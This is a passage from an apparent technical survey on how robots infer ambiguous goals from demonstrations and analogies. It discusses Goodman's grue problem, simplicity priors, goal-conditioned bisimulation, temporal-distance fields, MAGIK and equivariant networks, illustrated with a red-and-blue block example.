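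Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a method that trains more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This worked in the corner maze even when only 1% of the training levels were separating levels. If there are no separating levels, the method can't train on them more often unless it can create some by editing other levels.

### The other rules that fit

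*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin et al., 2022) calls a task ambiguous when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples. By this definition, telling two readings apart rarely removes the ambiguity, because other readings may still fit. For example, if the demonstrator takes the red block after a swap, she may want whatever is red or that particular block.

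There are also many rules that nobody would think of. Suppose there are ten possible settings, with two blocks in each. A goal rule chooses one block per setting, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Each noiseless example in a new setting halves the number of rules that fit. After nine such examples, two rules are left, and they disagree about the tenth setting. At every stage, exactly half of the remaining rules choose each block in any setting that hasn't come up yet, so a robot that only eliminated rules would learn nothing about new settings.

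Costinescu and Burschka were inspired by version spaces, a classic artificial intelligence tool for representing all the hypotheses that fit the data, from most specific to most general. A version space can keep track of the remaining rules, but choosing between them requires another method.

Most of the 1,024 rules seem absurd, but Goodman (1955) shows in *The New Riddle of Induction* that it is hard to justify ignoring them. He defines "grue" as a word that applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second implies that emeralds first examined after that time will be blue. Goodman concludes that regularities can be found anywhere.

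A similar rule for blocks is "take the red one until the end of the year, and the one on the left after that". Until the year ends, every demonstration of "whatever is red" also fits this rule, including those with swapped blocks. To reject the rule before then, the robot must already prefer some rules to others.

Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a particular time. He defines a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before that time if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before that time, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" is the word that mentions a time. For goals, another reason to allow such references is that people often want particular times and places. For example, someone who asks a robot to put the keys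 back where they were means a particular place.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman's own solution is to look at which words people have used in past predictions. "Green" has a long record of this and "grue" has none, so he prefers the hypothesis that uses "green". The same test rules out the rule that changes at the end of the year. But it doesn't help a robot choose between "whatever is red" and "the block on my left", because "red" and "left" both have long records. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and neither has the better-established words, Goodman's theory doesn't endorse either.

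### Simple in which frame?

The most common answer to Goodman is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a precise version, named after Ray Solomonoff. Roughly, it measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that produces its predictions, and each extra bit of length halves the hypothesis's starting probability. "All emeralds are green" should then start with a higher probability than "all emeralds are grue", because a program for the second has to include the date and the change.

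But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, the program for "green" is longer than the program for "grue". Neth points out that without a reason to prefer one language, simplicity gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

This matters in practice for goals because robots use different frames of reference. In the room's frame, "that place in the room" is a fixed pair of numbers, (−1,1), but for "the spot one metre ahead of me and one metre to my left" the program has to look up the robot's position and heading and convert. In the robot's own frame, the second goal is a fixed pair of numbers and the first needs the conversion. A preference for short programs therefore favours the absolute reading in the room's frame and the indexical reading in the robot's frame.

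Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is less worried by this kind of argument. He says that "grue" goes against the grain of the world, and that people who choose such concepts shouldn't be surprised when their predictions go wrong. This seems fair for emeralds, but it doesn't help us choose between two frames of reference, because both can fit the world. Sailors, for example, use port and starboard, which depend on the ship, as well as compass directions, which don't.

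He also argues that the choice of vocabulary matters less as problems get larger. Translating between two similar languages usually lengthens a description by at most a constant amount or factor, so it barely affects how complexity grows with the size of the problem. But the descriptions of two readings of one short goal may differ in length by only a few symbols, in which case the constant decides between them.

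Another reply is that the starting preference eventually stops mattering. Neth explains that different Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. Separating examples can make this happen quickly. Suppose the wrong reading's program is 10 bits shorter, so the odds start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in its favor. If each separating example divides those odds by 19, as above, three examples make the right reading more probable, since 19³ is 6,859. Overcoming a 20-bit advantage takes five.

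Without examples that separate the two readings, the preference stays as strong as it was at the start. The priors' predictions about the next data converge, but their predictions about a swap that never happens can still differ. Neth stresses that long-run convergence gives us no reason to expect green over grue after a finite number of emeralds. He adds that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff priors exactly, and that computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge.

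Neural networks are biased toward simplicity even when nobody chooses a prior for them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that they learn in a way qualitatively similar to Solomonoff's scheme, but also that a suitable choice of machine can make any string simple. The form of a robot's input may likewise affect which reading is simpler. With a camera on the robot's head, "left" is a side of the picture, while with a camera on the ceiling, "that place in the room" is a fixed group of pixels.

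Even a good measure of simplicity can favour a wrong account of what the demonstrator wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a program that tries to infer both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. They argue that in any reasonable programming language, the simplest accounts include absurd ones, such as that she wants nothing and behaves as she does regardless. They also argue that any sensible account has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which she wants the opposite and acts against her own wishes.

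To use the 5% error rate in the calculation above, the robot has to assume that people usually get the block they want. This assumption is very reasonable, but the robot cannot learn it just by watching. A demonstrator who wants the red block and takes the wrong one 5% of the time behaves exactly like one who wants the other block and takes the wrong one 95% of the time, so no demonstration can separate the two, even in a swapped scene.

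### One example and an unseen change

Some learning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In a theorem by Leslie Valiant that Aaronson presents, the learner has a finite list H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and sees m random examples. If

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples is correct in at least a share 1 − ε of future cases. For four readings, an error rate ε of 1% and a failure probability δ of 5%, this comes to 100 × ln 80, or about 440 examples.

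The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considers the theorem's most serious drawback. Even if they do, a reading may be wrong in every swapped scene and still meet the standard if these scenes make up less than 1% of the total. If the robot then moves to a house where the blocks are always swapped, this reading is wrong every time.

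Specification by analogy is the hardest case, because there is often only one example, and the goal has to be carried out in a setting that differs from the one shown. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, give a program a single demonstration in which someone arranges simple shapes. The goal might be to put the triangle between the circle and the square, close to both, or just close to the square. In the eight tasks they tested with a simulated user, the goals the program learned from the demonstration alone didn't carry over to a new layout. They conclude that the right goal can't be determined from the demonstration alone, and let the program ask questions.

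The robot also has to infer which transformation leads from the old setting to the new one. A swap and a repainting can produce the same picture, but the swap moves the target from (−1,1) to (1,1), while the repainting leaves it at (−1,1). So even if the transformation is known to apply to the target, the picture doesn't determine where the robot should reach.

With the carrot and the radish, the match seems obvious because each board has only one vegetable. If the second board has a radish where the carrot was and an orange pepper next to it, the robot could match the carrot with either. Matching by place makes the goal a diced radish, and matching by colour makes it a diced pepper.

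The new setting may also be the first one in which the two readings lead to different actions. If the robot dices the pepper and the user objects, the objection is the robot's first example that separates the readings, but by then the pepper is already diced.

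## How do analogy-based learning methods choose a reading?

A robot that has seen one example must still act in an unfamiliar scene, so any method that learns from analogous examples ends up with a reading of the goal, even if nobody chose one. That reading comes from the method's criterion for counting two tasks as the same.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, who gave the example of dicing a radish the way one diced a carrot, start from an explicit definition of sameness. Their method, goal-conditioned bisimulation, learns which tasks are alike from recorded behaviour, without anyone having to label tasks as analogous.

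### When two tasks count as the same

Bisimulation is an older way of grouping states that look different but work alike, so that a robot can treat them as one. Two states belong to the same group if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading from either one into any given group.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues group tasks instead, meaning pairs of a state and a goal. Two tasks (s₁, g₁) and (s₂, g₂) are equivalent if, for every action a,

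R(s₁, a, g₁) = R(s₂, a, g₂)

and if a is equally likely to lead from either task into any given group of tasks. As before, R is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Opening a brown drawer and opening a white one in the same place are equivalent if both slide alike, because any movement of the hand that opens one also opens the other.

This definition is too strict for practical use. If the white drawer sticks slightly, the two tasks stop being equivalent altogether. The team therefore uses a distance, which is small when two tasks are nearly alike. The distance also drops the demand that every action match, and compares only the actions that the robot's policy would take:

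d(task 1, task 2) = |r₁ − r₂| + γW

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the policy's next action in each task, and W is the distance between the two tasks one step later. If the result of an action is uncertain, W is a Wasserstein distance, which matches the possible outcomes of one task with those of the other in the way that minimizes the average distance between them. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments, makes later differences count slightly less.

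The paper proves that this distance limits how differently the policy can perform on two tasks. If V is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect, then

|V(s₁, g₁) − V(s₂, g₂)| ≤ d(task 1, task 2)

So a robot that does well at one task will do about as well at any task close to it, even if the user regards the two as entirely different requests.

### Adding a task to a picture

The method trains two neural networks. The first, φ, takes a picture of a state and a picture of a goal and turns them into a list of 256 numbers, which serves as a code for the task. Training repeatedly picks two recorded steps at random and adjusts φ to reduce

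(‖φ(s₁, g₁) − φ(s₂, g₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ‖φ(s₁′, g₁) − φ(s₂′, g₂)‖)²

where s₁′ and s₂′ are the next states and ‖ ‖ measures how far apart two codes are. This pushes the distance between the codes towards the distance d between the tasks.

The second network, ψ, encodes a single state. It learns by reducing

([φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)] − [ψ(g) − ψ(s)])²

The term φ(g, g) is the code of a task that is already finished, so it works as a zero point. If we leave it out for simplicity, training makes ψ(g) − ψ(s) approximately equal to φ(s, g), and the code of a task becomes the difference between the codes of its goal and its start. For an example (s₁, g₁) and a new state s₂, the missing goal g₂ should then satisfy

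ψ(g₂) ≈ ψ(s₂) + φ(s₁, g₁)

In the kitchen, this means adding the code of dicing to the code of the whole radish. Language researchers had found that similar arithmetic works on codes for words, where Berlin minus Germany plus France is close to Paris.

To check the arithmetic, the team computed such sums and found the test-set picture whose code was nearest to each sum. When the example showed a finger pressing a button, the nearest picture also showed a pressed button, in the position and orientation of the new scene. When the example showed someone closing a drawer of another colour, the nearest picture showed the new scene's drawer closing. The appendix gives more examples, including one failure.

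The robot doesn't need the sum to act, because its policy takes two separate inputs, the code ψ(s) of the current state and the code φ(s, g) of the task. At test time, the policy gets φ(s₁, g₁) from the example in place of φ(s, g). If the two tasks have the same code, this substitution doesn't change what the policy does.

In one respect they can't stay the same for long. During training, φ(s, g) describes what remains to be done from the current state, so it changes as the robot works. The code of the example describes the whole task from beginning to end. Compositional plan vectors, an earlier method that the team used for comparison, deal with this by subtraction. If c(o₀, o_T) is the code of everything that happens between the first and last pictures of a demonstration, and c(o₀, o_t) is the code of what has happened by time t, then the robot receives

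v_t = c(o₀, o_T) − c(o₀, o_t)

which represents the part still to do.

### Drawers and a button

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested their method with a simulated robot arm. The main test scene had two stacked drawers with a button on top. The robot had to either slide the top drawer to a given position or press the button, which opened or closed the bottom drawer. The drawers' position, orientation and colour varied, and the scene included up to four other objects. In some runs, real video played in the background as a distraction. The training data were 50,000 steps recorded from a noisy scripted policy that reached its goal in about 80% of attempts.

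In the standard test, the robot received a picture of the goal in its own scene. In the analogy test, it received a start and a goal from another scene. The success rates are averages over five training runs:

| Method | True goal image | Analogous example | True goal image, with video | Analogous example, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 0.440 | 0.403 | 0.322 | 0.303 |
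| Variational autoencoder | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| The same, with the starting scene as context | 0.452 | 0.234 | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| Compositional plan vectors | 0.228 | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.121 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.363 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.145 |

A variational autoencoder learns to compress a picture and reconstruct it. With the true goal image and no video, it did better than bisimulation, but its success fell by almost half when the goal came from another scene. To reproduce a picture, the code must keep the colour of the drawer, which is only a distraction in the analogy test. Contrastive predictive coding learns which pictures occur close together in time.

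Bisimulation's success rate fell only slightly, from 0.440 to 0.403. The drop is smaller than the uncertainty in the two averages, whose standard errors are 0.026 and 0.041. Most failures seem to have had little to do with misreading the example, since the robot failed more than half the time even with a picture of the exact goal. The comparison is less informative about compositional plan vectors, because they were meant to be trained on pairs of matching demonstrations and here had to learn from single ones.

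To make an analogous example, the team shifted and turned the drawers in the test scene. They usually also changed the drawers' colour, the other objects and the background video. The robot succeeded if it reached the corresponding state in its own scene, so the test required it to ignore colour and carry over pose. A robot that pulled the handle to the same point in the room as in the example would have failed, although that is also a way of doing the same thing.

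The scenes also contained only one stack of drawers. An example could have meant "open the top drawer" or "open the green drawer", but no scene had a green drawer next to a white one, so the robot never had to choose. The experiment shows that the method can transfer a task to a different-looking scene with one obvious counterpart, but not what happens with two blocks.

### The two blocks again

Someone again swaps the blocks after the demonstrator has taken the red one on her left. Suppose that the robot has only two actions, "reach left" and "reach right", and that each takes one step. The rewards are:

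| Task | Reach left | Reach right |
|---|---|---|
| The example: take the red block, on the left | 1 | 0 |
| After the swap: take the block on the left, now blue | 1 | 0 |
| After the swap: take the red block, now on the right | 0 | 1 |

The strict definition of equivalence requires the same reward for the same action. Reaching for the left block after the swap meets this condition and reaching for the red one doesn't, so the reading under the strict definition is "the block on my left".

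But this depends on how the engineer described the actions. Many robots have a library of skills such as "grasp the red object" and "grasp the blue object". If these are the two actions, their rewards in the example are 1 and 0. After the swap, the rewards are still 1 and 0 if the goal is to take the red block, but 0 and 1 if the goal is to take the left block. The strict definition now gives "whatever is red", even though the blocks, the demonstration and the robot's abilities are the same as before.

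Many of the analogies in the drawer experiment would also fail the strict definition. The arm's actions move its hand along the x, y and z axes. If these axes stay fixed while the drawers turn by 90 degrees, the movement that opened the top drawer in the example pushes sideways against it. The same action leads to different rewards, so the two tasks aren't equivalent.

The distance d allows such analogies because it compares each task's own best action, but it also allows many others. In the block scene, a good policy earns 1 in the example by reaching left. After the swap, it earns 1 by reaching left if its goal is the left block, or right if its goal is the red block. In all three cases it reaches its goal after one step. If it then stays there, the rewards never differ, so the distance between any two of these tasks is zero.

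The same happens with longer tasks. Suppose that actions have certain outcomes, that one task takes n steps and the other m, and that the robot stays at its goal once it gets there and goes on earning 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

d = |γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹| / (1 − γ)

which depends on nothing except the two numbers of steps. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button in 20 steps and opening the drawer in 20 steps are at distance zero. Opening the drawer in 20 steps and opening it in 60, because the hand started further away, are at a distance of about 27.

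Hansen-Estruch and colleagues mention this problem in their discussion, where they list as a limitation that the number of steps the policy needs is a determining factor in how close two tasks are. This limitation is serious when the example is ambiguous. If φ matched the distance perfectly, both readings would have the same code after the swap, and the policy would receive identical inputs for two different goals. It would have to do the same thing for both, even when given a picture of the right goal.

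The trained network evidently didn't match the distance perfectly, since the pictures it grouped together showed similar tasks, not just tasks of similar length. Networks start with different codes for different pictures, and training on limited data may not remove all the differences, even though matching the distance doesn't require keeping them.

The arithmetic does not decide between the readings either. Suppose that ψ(s) lists the coordinates of the robot's hand. In the example, the hand goes from (0,0) to (−1,1), so the code of the task is (−1,1). After the swap, the hand starts from (0,0) again, and adding the code gives (−1,1), where the blue block now lies. Suppose instead that ψ(s) lists the hand's distances from the red block and the blue block, in that order. In the example, these go from (1.41, 1.41) to (0, 2), so the code of the task is (−1.41, 0.59). After the swap, both distances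 are again 1.41 at the start, and adding the code gives (0, 2), which places the hand on the red block.

Both versions of ψ fit the example. If the agent instead walks to (0,2) and its hand starts from there, the second version still leads to the red block, but the first leads to (−1,3), which is empty.

The information ψ keeps depends on its training. In the drawer simulator, the reward depends only on the positions of the drawer handles and the button, so it doesn't train the network to keep colour, and the same tasks appear in the data in many colours. A designer who wanted colour to matter could build a simulator that rewards opening the green drawer but not the white one. The same two pictures from the same user would then produce a different result.

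So the rewards, the dynamics of the scene (including the available actions) and the training data determine the reading before the user supplies an example. Two users who show the same pictures but mean different things therefore get the same φ(s₁, g₁).

### What has to change

A more recent method is meant to describe tasks without losing the differences between them. In *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't practise further. Suppose the recordings show someone opening a drawer while the window is open. The robot should be able to open the drawer when the window is shut, even if no recording shows this combination.

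Analogy-based learning methods divide each state into the parts that must change to reach the goal and the parts that need not change, which are context. If the goal is to open the drawer, the drawer and the robot's arm must change, and the window is context. If the goal is to open the window, the drawer is context instead. These methods treat two tasks as the same if the parts that must change start alike and end alike.

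The robot has to work out this division from the recordings. Kim and colleagues begin with the *temporal distance* d\*(x, g), which is the smallest number of steps in which one can get from x to g. By itself it has the weakness of the bisimulation distance, because different tasks can take equally many steps. The method therefore compares the start and the goal from every other state. For each state x, it asks how much further away the goal is than the start:

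α(s, g)(x) = d\*(x, g) − d\*(x, s)

The paper calls this function of x a temporal distance difference field.

A small room shows how it works. Let the drawer and the window each be open or shut, and let each change take one step. The table gives the field of three tasks, as measured from each of the room's four states:

| Measured from | Open the drawer, window shut | Open the drawer, window open | Open the window, drawer shut |
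|---|---|---|---|
| Both shut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the drawer open | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the window open | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both open | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three tasks take one step, so we need their fields, rather than a single number, to tell them apart. The field for opening the drawer is the same whether the window is open or shut, because any steps needed for the window appear in both distances and cancel. The field for opening the window is different, since a robot in a room with only the drawer open is further from that goal than from the start.

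Kim and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the field depends only on the parts that must change and contains enough information for the robot to act optimally. One assumption is that each state can be described consistently using the same parts, such as drawer and arm, no matter which state it is compared with. They accept that real environments may violate this assumption.

A field has one value for every state, which is far too many to store. In practice, the method learns two networks, u and v, whose outputs multiply to approximate the distance from x to g. The field is then approximately

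u(x) · (v(g) − v(s))

and the robot only needs to keep the difference v(g) − v(s). As in the earlier method, the code of a task is a difference between two codes of states, but its training doesn't depend on matching the rewards of different tasks.

The cancellation is less exact here because the networks learn a discounted cost instead of the number of steps, and discounted costs don't simply add up. In the small room, with γ = 0.99, the learned quantity for opening the drawer, measured from the state with only the drawer open, would be 1 if the task leaves the window shut and 0.99 if the task leaves the window open, which is a negligible difference. If changing the window took 50 steps, however, the second number would be about 0.61, and the window would no longer be mere context. The paper acknowledges in general terms that it can't guarantee that the practical code ignores context.

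The second part of the method handles combinations of state and task that are missing from the recordings. It processes the current state and the task's code in separate networks and multiplies the results, which makes it easier to handle a new pairing of a familiar state and a familiar task. One policy proposes the change to make over the next 10 to 30 steps, and another carries it out.

Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated manipulation environments from OGBench, a benchmark for robots that learn to reach goals from recordings. Their method succeeded in 56.3% of attempts on average, compared with 39.6% for the strongest alternative, which used the same new task codes without the multiplication. When an existing kind of goal code replaced the new ones, that alternative scored 39.3%. So the new codes added almost nothing by themselves, and the gain came mainly from combining them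 with new states.

In a further test, the team removed all recordings of certain combinations, such as opening the drawer while the window was shut and unlocked. A robot could still succeed by a detour: locking the window, opening the drawer as in the recordings, and unlocking the window again. In the scene with the drawer and window, the new method solved 73% of such tasks directly, and the best alternative solved 51%.

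When the team replaced the new code in their system with the bisimulation code, average success fell from 56.3% to 1.4%. They attribute the drop to two problems with bisimulation: it merges tasks whose rewards look alike, and it depends on a policy that may be poor. The result fits the calculation above, but it isn't a retest of the original method, which used different policies and environments.

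The new method did much worse with camera images than with exact measurements of the scene. It averaged 31.2% on five environments with images, while an existing method without analogies averaged 62.0%. It never succeeded on either button puzzle. This matters for goals given by example because the example is usually a picture or a video.

### Does a better description settle the reading?

The OGBench tests don't show how these methods choose a reading, because the robot always received the actual goal for its own scene and never had to infer it from somebody else's example. It used analogies to reach that goal, by reusing what it had learned elsewhere.

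If the task with the two blocks is only to reach for one of them, the hand's position must change. In the example, it moves from the centre to the left. The arrangement of the blocks is context, and it cancels if rearranging them takes the same number of extra steps wherever the hand is. In that case, reaching left after the swap has the same field as the example, unlike reaching for the red block. The method would therefore infer the reading "the block on my left".

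Now let the demonstrator put the red block in a box. Suppose that each block can be on the left, on the right or in the box, that blocks can share a place, and that moving a block between any two places takes one step. If we ignore the hand, what must change in the example is the red block's place, from left to box. After the swap, there are two candidates:

- the red block goes from right to box
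- the blue block goes from left to box

Neither has exactly the same field as the example. Two blocks can be arranged in three places in nine ways, so we can measure the fields from each arrangement and add up the absolute differences. The total is 6 for the red block and 8 for the blue one, so a robot that chooses by the nearest field takes the red block.

So if a demonstrator wants "the block on my left", these methods infer her goal correctly when she reaches for the block and incorrectly when she puts it away. If she wants "whatever is red", they get it right when she puts the block away and wrong when she reaches for it. The field describes both tasks accurately, but the results differ because the two tasks require different parts of the scene to move.

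The calculation favours the red block because the description of the state tracks each block separately, not because of the block's colour. Putting a block in a box doesn't change its colour, so colour is context and cancels. If someone repaints the blocks instead of swapping them, the nearest field belongs to the original block, which is now blue. The robot has therefore inferred a goal about that particular block, whatever its colour.

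The division into what must change and what need not change therefore describes what the task does to the target but can leave out why that target was chosen, since the reason may be a property that never changes. For example, a person who asks for the ripe tomatoes from a bowl is using ripeness to select them and doesn't want it changed. To represent "whatever is red", the method would need to keep colour in the goal even though colour stays the same, and nothing in a single example indicates that it should.

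In this sense, the method represents the ambiguity better but doesn't resolve it. A code that gives two readings the same value can't represent the user's choice between them, even if the robot learns it. If the readings have distinct codes, an additional example from outside the stabiliser could indicate which one the user means.

### Redrawing the new target as the old one

Another approach leaves the choice to the designer. In *MAGIK*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) consider an agent that has learned to pick apples and now has to pick oranges. The agent keeps its old policy, but a neural network redraws each orange as an apple in the policy's input, so the policy steers the agent toward it.

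The network is a variational autoencoder that splits each observation into a code z, which describes the layout, and a code c, which describes the scene's class. To redraw a scene, the network keeps z, replaces c with the class the designer specifies, and produces a new picture from the two. A penalty during training discourages the codes from containing the same information. A few labelled examples ensure that c stands for the intended classes and not some other grouping of the pictures.

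In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid with a green ball and a red ball and learned to pick up only the green one. The team defined four classes: only the red ball in view, only the green ball, both, or neither. They then set the agent three new tasks and wrote a substitution rule for each:

| New task | Substitution | Red balls picked, out of 10 | Green balls picked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
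| Pick the red ball, with no green ball present | "Only red" becomes "only green" | 8.2 | – |
| Pick both balls | "Only red" becomes "only green" | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Pick only the red ball, with both present | "Only red" becomes "only green"; "only green" becomes "neither"; "both" becomes "only red" and then "only green" | 9.0 | 0.0 |

Without the redrawing, the old policy picked about two red balls out of ten in each task. Retraining it for a new task worked about as well as redrawing but took around 10,000 more training steps. Palattuparambil and colleagues used 600 labelled examples, less than 1% of the original training data, though a program, not a person, supplied the labels. In a second experiment, a simulated arm had learned to reach a blue target. When the network changed the colour of red, green and yellow targets to blue, the arm reached them at least 19 times out of 20.

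In the third task of the grid experiment, the balls and the grid are the same as in training, and only the goal has changed. The agent therefore couldn't infer from any picture of the scene that it should now go for the red ball. That information is in the substitution rule, which the designer wrote with the new goal in mind.

Another method, which has no such rule, trains a network to redraw pictures from the new environment to look like pictures from the old one. In the task with only a red ball, it should have turned red into green. It left the ball red because scenes with only a red ball had already occurred in the old environment. The agent picked 2.06 red balls out of ten, about as many as with no redrawing. Making the new scene look familiar doesn't determine which old object the red ball should correspond to.

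*MAGIK* avoids the ambiguity of examples by not inferring the goal from one. The reading is explicit, so a designer can inspect and change it. But someone must know the right substitution in advance and have chosen classes that can express it. Palattuparambil and colleagues assume that scenes split cleanly into class and layout, and acknowledge that real scenes may not. When they tried to add a ball to a scene that had none, the network produced an ambiguous picture because the layout contained no place for the ball.

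In the experiments, the classes record which colours are in view, while the layout code determines where the balls are. A designer can therefore tell the agent to treat red as green. But if the user wanted the ball on the left, whatever its colour, no substitution could express that, because a scene with red on the left and green on the right belongs to the same class as its mirror image.

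## What happens when invariance or equivariance is built into the learner?

A designer can also influence how the robot interprets examples before it sees any, by choosing a neural network that can represent only invariant or equivariant functions. Image recognition has long relied on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture. When a cat moves to the right, the network's response to it moves to the right too, so the network doesn't need training examples of cats in every position. Robot designers now use similar networks for rotations and reflections.

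### Symmetry of the world and symmetry of the goal rule

When engineers call a robot's task symmetric, they may be making a claim about the world or a claim about the goal.

Let V(s, g) be the highest total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s with goal g. A transformation h is a symmetry of the world if

V(hs, hg) = V(s, g)

so that transforming the start and the goal together makes the task neither easier nor harder. For example, if a robot can push a cup from the middle of a round table to the north edge, it should be able to push it to the east edge after the table, the cup and the robot have all made a quarter turn. Physics and experiment can settle whether this is true. Gravity doesn't care about the turn, but a wall close to the east edge might get in the way.

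A symmetry h of the goal rule G satisfies the equivariance condition G(hs) = hG(s), where the state s is the setting. Experiments on the table cannot confirm that this condition holds, because it depends on what the user meant.

In the two-block scene, let h be the reflection that sends (u,v) to (−u,v), which swaps the red block at (−1,1) with the blue block at (1,1). The world is symmetric under h if the robot's arm works equally well on both sides. The demonstrator took the block at (−1,1), so hG(s) is (1,1). If she meant "whatever is red", the target after the reflection is also (1,1). If she meant "the block on my left", the target is still (−1,1), so the goal rule is not symmetric although the physics is the same.

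The reverse can also happen. If a wall stops the arm from reaching (1,1), the world is no longer symmetric, but a user who wants whatever is red still wants the block at (1,1).

A designer can build in the symmetry of the world without choosing a reading. Suppose that the policy is equivariant when state and goal change together, so π(hs, hg) = hπ(s, g). If the goal comes from an equivariant rule, then

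π(hs, G(hs)) = π(hs, hG(s)) = hπ(s, G(s))

and everything the robot does is transformed along with the scene. If the goal comes from some other rule, the first equality fails, and the same policy simply pursues a goal that wasn't transformed.

### A robot that already has its goal

Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, use only the symmetry of the world. They start with a group of transformations, which is a set whose members one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a table. They call a decision process group-invariant if every h in the group satisfies

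p(hs′ | hs, ha) = p(s′ | s, a) and r(hs, ha, hg) = r(s, a, g)

Here p is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r is the reward. Let Q\*(s, a, g) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect if it begins with action a. The paper proves that

Q\*(hs, ha, hg) = Q\*(s, a, g) and π\*(hs, hg) = hπ\*(s, g)

where π\* is the best policy. The proof treats the state and the goal as one larger state and applies an earlier theorem about processes without goals. The idea behind it is simple. If we rotate every action in a plan, the new plan leads through rotated states with the same probabilities and collects the same rewards. We can also rotate it back, so neither task can have a better plan than the other.

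The method has a critic, which estimates how good an action is, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic uses one network to encode the state and action and another to encode the goal, and its estimate is the inner product of the two codes. Training raises this product for states that the robot later reached and lowers it for random states, so nobody has to design a reward.

Each code contains 64 lists of eight numbers, one for each rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees. Rotating the input by 45 degrees moves every number one place along its list. A smaller version with four rotations and one list shows why this helps. Suppose the state and action have the code (3, 0, 1, 0) and the goal has the code (2, 0, 0, 1). Their inner product is 3 × 2 = 6. If everything makes a quarter turn, the codes become (0, 3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 0), and the product is still 6. If only the goal turns, the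 product is 3 × 1 = 3, so the critic can still distinguish the goal's new position from its old one.

The team also tried reducing each list to a single number. This makes each code invariant by itself, so the product stays the same even if only the goal turns. The robot learned much more slowly with these codes.

The actor is equivariant. When the state and goal rotate, the horizontal part of its movement rotates with them, while the height and the opening of the gripper stay the same.

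The equivariant method helped most when data were scarce. With five recorded demonstrations of a reaching task, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the same method without equivariance. With ten, the figures were 97% and 90%. On a pushing task, they were 60% and 45% with ten demonstrations, and 73% and 68% with fifty. In a separate test, the robot practised only with goals in one quarter of its workspace and then received goals from all of it. The equivariant version did better, though both did worse than after practising everywhere. An ordinary network did best on a task in which the robot moves an object between bins. The goals there hardly varied in position, so building in the symmetry had little benefit.

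In all these experiments, the robot received the position or a picture of its own goal, so it never had to use an example from another scene to work out which block somebody wanted.

### When the goal is a sentence

A written instruction doesn't rotate when the table does. *EquAct* (2025) presents itself as the first work to identify this invariance explicitly for robot policies, and its network enforces it. If ℓ is the instruction, the policy satisfies

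π(hs, ℓ) = hπ(s, ℓ)

This looks like the condition on Tangri and colleagues' actor, but here the goal on the left-hand side stays the same. The same words must lead to a transformed action, so the designer has assumed an equivariant goal rule for every instruction. "Put the bowl on the plate" fits this assumption, but "Push the bowl towards the window" doesn't if the table turns and the window stays where it is.

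*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper tests the model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, after rotating the table, the objects and the arm by up to 30 degrees in either direction. On the tasks that vary the goal, the average success rate rose from 41.5% to 90.4%. With rotations of 35 and 45 degrees, it rose from 1.9% to 64.5%. On a real arm, success rose less, from 47.9% to 57.1%.

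The improvements are large, but a wrong goal rule could not have shown up in this test. The team produced the rotations by moving the camera around the scene and converting the arm's position and movements to match, so the correct target always rotated with everything else.

Another such model, *EquiVLA* (2026), raised average success on LIBERO from 78.1% to 92.6%. In one test on a real robot, a block with the letter A lies in one of the table's four corners, and the robot has to put a block with the letter I next to it to spell "AI". The equivariant model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, and the ordinary one in 13. *EquiVLA* builds in only rotations, and this choice matters for the task. Both letters look the same in a mirror, so a network that was also equivariant under reflections would have to spell "IA" in the mirror image of any scene where it spells "AI".

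### Two identical blocks

Equivariance also limits what a rule can choose. Xie and Smidt's condition on symmetric inputs, which already came up for two identical red blocks, has a one-line proof. Suppose that a transformation leaves the setting unchanged, so hx = x. Then

G(x) = G(hx) = hG(x)

The first equality holds because x and hx are the same setting, and the second because G is equivariant. So h must also leave the target unchanged.

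With identical blocks at (−1,1) and (1,1), the reflection leaves the scene unchanged but moves every point except those with u = 0, so the network can't pick either block as its target. More training doesn't help, because the proof covers every rule the network can represent.

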